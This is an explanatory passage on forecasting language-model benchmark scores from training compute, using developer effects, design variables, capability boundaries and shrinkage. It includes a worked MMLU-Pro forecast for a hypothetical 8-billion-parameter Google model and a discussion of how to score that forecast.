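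Forecasts can be very accurate within a single training recipe. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that curves fitted to smaller models predicted a score of 0.384 for a model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which scored 0.387. The scores are on CORE, a combination of 22 tasks. Forecasts across developers are much rougher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites Owen's finding that compute predicts benchmark scores only moderately well.

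### Developer and family effects

The simplest way to improve a forecast is to account for who developed the model. In the full sample of Mertens and colleagues, the developer accounts for 18% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained. Taken at face value, these shares imply that knowing the developer cuts the typical error by about 15%. If the remaining errors follow a bell curve, forecasts for the ten main developers' models would still miss by 7 or 8 points on average when MMLU-Pro scores are near 40%.

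A family effect adjusts a forecast for the recipe that a family of models shares. Ruan and colleagues gave each family its own slope and starting level, but a forecaster can't estimate both from only one model in the family. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) gives every family the same slopes and lets only the starting levels differ, so testing one small model from a new family is enough to forecast a larger one.

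A test of this method on 12 benchmarks used only the smallest model from each test family. The method often had lower errors than formulas based on compute alone. On some benchmarks, though, a version without family effects did about as well, so they aren't always worth adding.

### Extra variables

A forecaster could also try to measure what makes a family efficient. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded the design and training data of 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They predicted scores using decision trees, which sort models by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether code made up more than 20% of the training text. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on models left out of the fit.

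| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Size and tokens only | With design and data added | Reduction from the extra variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |

The extra variables reduced the forecast error on every benchmark, but model size and training tokens reduced it more. On MMLU, size and tokens cut the error by more than 8 points, while all the other variables together cut it by less than half a point.

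Some of the trees' accuracy may come from partly identifying a model's family by its token count. Llama 2 7B and 70B, for instance, both trained on 2 trillion tokens. This would help explain why a simple formula using the same two variables had an error of 8.4 points on MMLU, twice that of the trees. If so, the trees' errors would be larger for models from a family that isn't in the data.

The most useful data variable was the share of code in the training text. Models with more than about 20–25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on several language tests. Liu and colleagues trained small models with different shares of code to check this, and the results largely agreed.

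This method is hard to apply to a new small model because developers often don't publish their data mixture. Liu and colleagues estimated the mixture by having each model write thousands of passages with no prompt and classifying the results. Their estimates of the share of web text had a correlation of 0.92 with the documented shares. But this requires the finished model, and anyone who has that can run the benchmark instead.

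The trees also can't extrapolate. Liu and colleagues designed them for models trained on 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens, and most recent small models are well outside that range. A tree with no split above 3 trillion tokens will make the same prediction for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens as for one trained on 3 trillion, if the models are otherwise identical.

### Capability boundaries

The third method estimates how high a good model can score instead of how high a typical one will. In *Prescriptive Scaling*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute. They did this with the pinball loss, which for a score y and a boundary q is

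loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

With τ at 0.98, a model 10 points above the curve adds 49 times as much to the fitting loss as one 10 points below it. The fitted curve therefore has only about 2% of models above it.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. They did this three times, with the last test period ending in March 2025. They measured the coverage error, which is the gap between 98% and the share of new models under the boundary. Averaged over six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 percentage points for the S-curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The S-curve's error stayed within 2 points on MMLU-Pro and three other benchmarks.

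Only 2% of models should beat the boundary, so an error of 2 percentage points could mean that twice as many do.

The boundary for MATH Level 5 kept rising. The one fitted to models released by June 2024 was too low for models released in the next three months. Zhang and colleagues later tested about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old boundaries still fit most benchmarks, but the main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mostly for models with high training compute. A mathematics boundary more than a few months old is therefore likely to be too low.

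| Method | What it adds to compute | How well it predicted | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or family effect | One constant per company or recipe | Cuts the typical error by about 15% within the sample | Needs at least one earlier model |
| Design and data variables | Code share, architecture and other features | Cuts errors by 3–28% on left-out models | Doesn't reach beyond 3 trillion tokens |
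| Capability boundary | A ceiling for strong models | Coverage within 2 points on four of six benchmarks | Doesn't predict a typical score |

These accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For a new small model from an established developer, the developer effect is the natural starting point because it needs little information. The boundary is then a good check on the upper end of the forecast.

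### A forecast for an 8-billion-parameter Google model

Suppose that Google announces a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a forecaster wants to predict its MMLU-Pro score.

The forecaster should first decide which evaluation setup the forecast is for. Phi-4's score differed by about 18 points between Microsoft's tests and the public leaderboard, more than most of the later adjustments. The regression mostly uses leaderboard scores, so the forecast should be for a test run the same way. For a different setup, the forecaster would have to test some past models with it and fit a new trend. A subset of models may be enough, since Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the full evaluation budget by choosing models spread across the range of compute.

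The stage of training also matters, though less for MMLU-Pro than for some other tests. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

The next step is to count the tokens, including repeats, and estimate training compute:

C = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²³ FLOPs

The base-10 logarithm of C is 23.982. The forecaster should also record whether the model was trained with a teacher model, as Google's earlier Gemma models were. If Google had trained the new model without one, Google's developer effect would probably be too high for it.

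With the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues estimated for the latest period and for Google, the forecast is

−21.10 + 0.789 × 23.982 + 0.692 + 0.627 = −0.86

This corresponds to a score of 0.30 after the correction for guessing, or 37% on the test itself.

The first estimate of the range uses the 41-fold spread among the main developers' models, measured from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Half of that spread on each side of the forecast is a factor of √41, or about 6.4, in compute. In log-odds, this is 0.789 × log₁₀(6.4), or 0.64. The forecast runs from −1.50 to −0.22 in log-odds. This is a score of 0.18 to 0.44 after the correction for guessing, or about 26% to 50% before it. If the regression were exactly right, about four in five such models would score within this range.

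### Shrinking the developer effect

A developer effect estimated from a handful of models partly reflects luck. A company whose only model did unusually well or badly will probably be closer to the average for similar developers with its next one. The forecaster should therefore move the estimate towards that average, which statisticians call shrinkage, and move it further when there are fewer models.

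If m is the average effect among similar developers and e is the effect estimated from one developer's n models, the shrunken effect is

m + w × (e − m), where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

σ measures how much models from the same developer vary, and τ measures how much developers differ from each other. (This τ is unrelated to the one in the pinball loss.) The 41-fold spread implies a σ of about 0.50 in log-odds. The ten developer effects average 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.36. With these values, σ²/τ² is about 1.85.

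| Number of separate models | Weight on the developer's own record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.92 |

If a well-funded newcomer's only model had an effect of 1.40, about the same as Microsoft's, shrinkage would reduce the newcomer's effect to 1.04 and its compute factor over small developers from 60 to 21.

Google has a longer record, so its estimate changes little. If its effect of 0.627 was estimated from five separate models, the shrunken effect is 0.69. The forecast rises from −0.86 to −0.80, or from 37% to 38% on the test.

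These weights are approximate. The standard deviation of 0.36 includes some sampling error, so the true differences between developers are probably smaller and the weights should be somewhat lower. Fine-tuned copies of one base model shouldn't count as separate models. The comparison group also matters, because an average of 0.84 is reasonable for a large laboratory, but the forecast for a small non-profit should start near zero.

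Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built shrinkage into their statistical model. They used data on 285 language models from 170 families and assumed that family effects follow a bell curve, which keeps the estimate for a family with little data close to the average. Their method also uses correlations between skills. A family that does well on logic puzzles tends to do well in mathematics too, so a good result on one test raises the forecast for the other.

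Cai and colleagues tested their forecasting method on large models from families whose smaller members were in the data, including Gemma 2 9B. Nearly all of the scores fell within the 95% prediction intervals. They also found that most of the intervals' width came from real variation between models and little from uncertainty in the fitted constants, so collecting more data of the same kind would do little to narrow them.

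### Widening the range

The range of 26% to 50% assumes that the regression is right and that only the new model varies. But the regressions that Mertens and colleagues ran on different samples give different forecasts for the same Google model, before any shrinkage:

| Models in the regression | Log-odds | Corrected score | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | −0.86 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 122 from major developers | −0.70 | 0.33 | 40% |
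| Major developers, lower half by compute | −0.78 | 0.32 | 38% |
| Major developers, upper half by compute | −0.22 | 0.44 | 50% |

Three of the forecasts are close together, but the fourth is 10 points higher than any of the others. It is based on only 61 models, some with very uncertain compute, so it shouldn't replace the main forecast. Still, it is a good reason to widen the range.

The standard deviation of these four forecasts is about 0.28 in log-odds. The standard error of Google's effect is 0.20, and the variation between models is 0.50. If the errors are independent, the total is

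√(0.50² + 0.20² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.61

For an 80% range, the forecaster multiplies this by 1.28, which gives 0.78 on each side of −0.80. The final forecast is 38%, with a range of 25% to 54%. The range is wide, but wanting a more precise answer is not a good enough reason to narrow it.

A smaller model from the same family would help. If Google released a 2-billion-parameter version first, the forecaster could test it and adjust the forecast for the larger model, as Maia Polo and colleagues did. The smaller model's scores would be better evidence about the new recipe than the average of Google's older models.

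### Comparing the forecast with the boundary

Zhang and colleagues put the 98th percentile for MMLU-Pro at 0.563 for 10²⁴ FLOPs, almost exactly the new model's compute. The forecaster has to check whether this score is corrected for guessing before comparing the two numbers. It is probably uncorrected, because Zhang and colleagues describe other scores from the same data as "raw accuracies". Phi-4's uncorrected leaderboard score of about 53% also fits this reading, since it would put the model just below the 98th percentile, as one would expect for an unusually strong model.

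The top of the forecast range, 54%, is therefore slightly below the 56% boundary. This is reassuring, because the 90th percentile for one company's model shouldn't normally be higher than the 98th percentile for all companies' models.

A boundary based on size gives a lower estimate. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the 98th percentile of scores to the number of parameters and the release date. They estimate 52% on MMLU-Pro for a 13-billion-parameter model released at the end of the period their data covers. Applying their coefficient of 0.47 to the natural logarithm of the number of parameters lowers this to about 46% for 8 billion parameters. The new model may beat that figure because it trained on 20 trillion tokens, more than many models of its size. But scores above 50% look less likely than the range alone suggests.

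### Progress since March 2025

The regression ends in March 2025, so a forecast made in late 2026 may need an adjustment for newer methods. On MMLU-Pro, Mertens and colleagues found no shared progress between their last two periods, and the old boundary held for models released up to March 2026. But ordinary models could still have improved by moving closer to that boundary.

Developers' published MMLU-Pro scores rose much faster. In Li's sample of open models, they increased by 0.8 points a month among models of the same size, which would add about 17 points between March 2025 and December 2026. Part of that increase comes from longer training, which the compute estimate already includes, and part probably comes from newer test setups and models that reason at length.

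The right adjustment depends heavily on which score the forecaster is predicting. For the old leaderboard setup, it is reasonable to make no adjustment, or to assume at most a doubling in efficiency, which would raise the forecast from 38% to 43%.

A forecast for a reasoning model should start from the scores of other reasoning models tested with similar limits on answer length, because a small correction won't be enough. Gemma 4 E2B, which has 2.3 billion effective parameters, scored 60.0% on MMLU-Pro in Google DeepMind's own tests, above the whole range forecast for a model more than three times its size.

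### Forecasts for other benchmarks

Google's effect of 0.627 is for MMLU-Pro, and we have little reason to expect the same value on other tests. The new model's ratio of 2,500 training tokens per parameter also matters, because Cai and colleagues found that extra tokens help some skills more than others. In their data, doubling the tokens raised mathematical skill almost twice as much as doubling the parameters did, while doubling the parameters raised common sense about twice as much as doubling the tokens did.

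The researchers also estimated the best design for each skill at different compute budgets. At 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, the best model for mathematics had 11.3 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, while the best for common sense had 180 billion parameters and 0.94 trillion tokens. Both designs are at the limits the researchers set, so the exact numbers mean little, but the contrast is large. The hypothetical Google model has a nearly ideal design for mathematics and a poor one for common sense, so a forecast based only on compute would probably be too low for mathematics and too high for common sense.

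The evidence on mathematics isn't entirely consistent. Maia Polo and colleagues, using many of the same benchmarks, found that model size mattered more than training tokens for a broader reasoning skill that included mathematics. Only a modest upward adjustment to the mathematics forecast would therefore be sensible.

For recall of obscure facts, the forecaster should use the number of parameters. Li's formula predicts that a typical 8-billion-parameter model will answer 39% of his questions correctly:

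0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(8) = 0.386

Instruction following depends mostly on post-training. Cai and colleagues found that model size and training tokens had a fairly weak effect on this skill, so the developer's most recent post-trained model is the best guide to a new model's score. Forecasts for GPQA and MuSR need especially wide ranges, because scores on them didn't rise consistently with model size.

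### Dropping outliers

Forecasters may be tempted to leave out a model that scores far above the trend because it can look like an error. In Zhang and colleagues' data, for example, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B called Benchmaxx scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. Leaked questions or overfitting to the tests could explain this, but the researchers didn't try to find the cause.

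Removing every such model would make scores look more predictable than they are. The 41-fold spread exists because some models do far better or worse than expected, and the next one may too. A forecaster should remove a model only for a specific fault, such as an incorrect token count or a broken test run, and should apply the same rule to models that score badly.

It is better to keep outliers in the data and limit their influence on the fit. Maia Polo and colleagues used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Zhang and colleagues used the 98th percentile instead of the maximum, partly to limit the influence of outliers. The maximum also tends to rise as people release more models, even if training methods haven't improved.

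### Letting Phi models change the slope

Keeping the Phi models in the data can make the trend line too flat, because these small models score well and pull up its lower end.

One unusually strong small model can worsen forecasts for both smaller and larger models. Suppose five ordinary models, trained with 10²¹, 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOPs, lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. The forecaster then adds a Phi-like model at 10²² FLOPs that is 1.4 log-odds above the line. An ordinary least-squares fit to all six models has a slope of 0.68. It overestimates an ordinary model at 10²¹ FLOPs by 0.43 log-odds and underestimates one at 10²⁶ by 0.11.

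The solution is to give Phi its own constant, as Mertens and colleagues do for Microsoft. In the example, the slope then returns to 0.79 and the constant accounts for the whole 1.4. The scores of several Phi models of different sizes would still help estimate the slope, but their overall lead would no longer distort it.

### Applying a small model's lead to a frontier model

A developer's advantage with small models may not carry over to large ones. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft leads Google by 1.38 log-odds among major developers' models with below-median compute, but by only 0.04 among those with above-median compute. Using the slope for each half, these leads are equivalent to an 18-fold advantage in compute for the smaller models and a 1.2-fold advantage for the larger ones.

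The estimates are uncertain, and Microsoft's lead over Meta shrank much less, from 37-fold to 10-fold. But the data don't support applying the 18-fold figure to a new frontier model from Microsoft.

A developer's advantage might fade at larger scale partly because larger models are easier to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with random choices of settings such as the learning rate. The share of choices that gave a loss close to the best one found rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Careful tuning will therefore give a developer a larger advantage over careless competitors at small scale. These models are tiny compared with Phi-4, and the study did not compare developers, so tuning can be only part of the explanation.

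### Correcting twice for the same cause

A developer effect already includes everything the company usually does differently, so the forecast for the new Google model adds no bonus for its teacher model. Maia Polo and colleagues likewise note that their effects for model families absorb data quality and post-training.

In the Gemma 2 experiment, training with a teacher model helped about as much as using 2.6 times the training compute. The first forecast for the new Google model should be raised only if its teacher helped more than the old ones did, and only by the difference. Adding the full gain would wrongly raise the forecast by 0.33 log-odds, from 37% to 43%.

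Better data, test practice and general progress are also easy to count twice. If a developer effect is estimated only from a company's newest models and the trend has no period effects, the developer effect already includes recent progress, and a further adjustment for the date would count that progress again. To avoid this, forecasters can write down what has changed since those models for each adjustment, and set the adjustment to zero if nothing has.

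### Scoring the forecast and updating the developer effect

The forecaster should publish the forecast, the evaluation setup and the compute estimate before the results come out. Otherwise, the forecaster can too easily choose the most flattering of several published scores afterwards. Ruan and colleagues similarly preregistered their fitted laws and committed to checking them against future models.

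If the new Google model scores 45%, that is inside the range of 25% to 54%, but one result is weak evidence about whether the range was the right width. Over many forecasts, about 80% of scores should fall inside their ranges. Ten forecasts are too few for a strict test, because even a forecaster with perfectly calibrated ranges would have a 12% chance of seeing six or fewer scores fall inside them.

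A forecast can also get good coverage just by giving very wide ranges. The pinball loss, where lower is better, avoids this because it penalises each percentile for its distance from the result. The table compares the forecast with one that leaves out Google's developer effect and uses only the 41-fold spread for its range.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Total pinball loss if the score is 45% |
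|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Google's effect and the wider range | 25% | 38% | 54% | 6.4 |
| Small developer's trend line | 20% | 27% | 37% | 18.7 |

The first forecast's total loss is 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.4. If the simpler forecast, which leaves out developer effects, had the lower loss over many models, those effects would be adding noise and the forecaster should drop them.

The result also updates Google's developer effect. A score of 45% is 0.39 after correcting for guessing, or −0.45 in log-odds. The trend for a small developer predicted −1.49, so this model's effect is 1.03. Averaging it with the five earlier models raises the estimate for Google from 0.63 to 0.69. After shrinkage, with the weight for six models, the effect rises from 0.69 to 0.73.

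That change is rightly small, even though the model beat its forecast by 7 points, because models from the same company vary so much. If the next two or three Google models also beat their forecasts, the company has probably changed something about its training, and the forecaster should give its recent models more weight than its old ones. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to test whether developer effects change over time, so the forecaster has to judge how quickly to discount older results.
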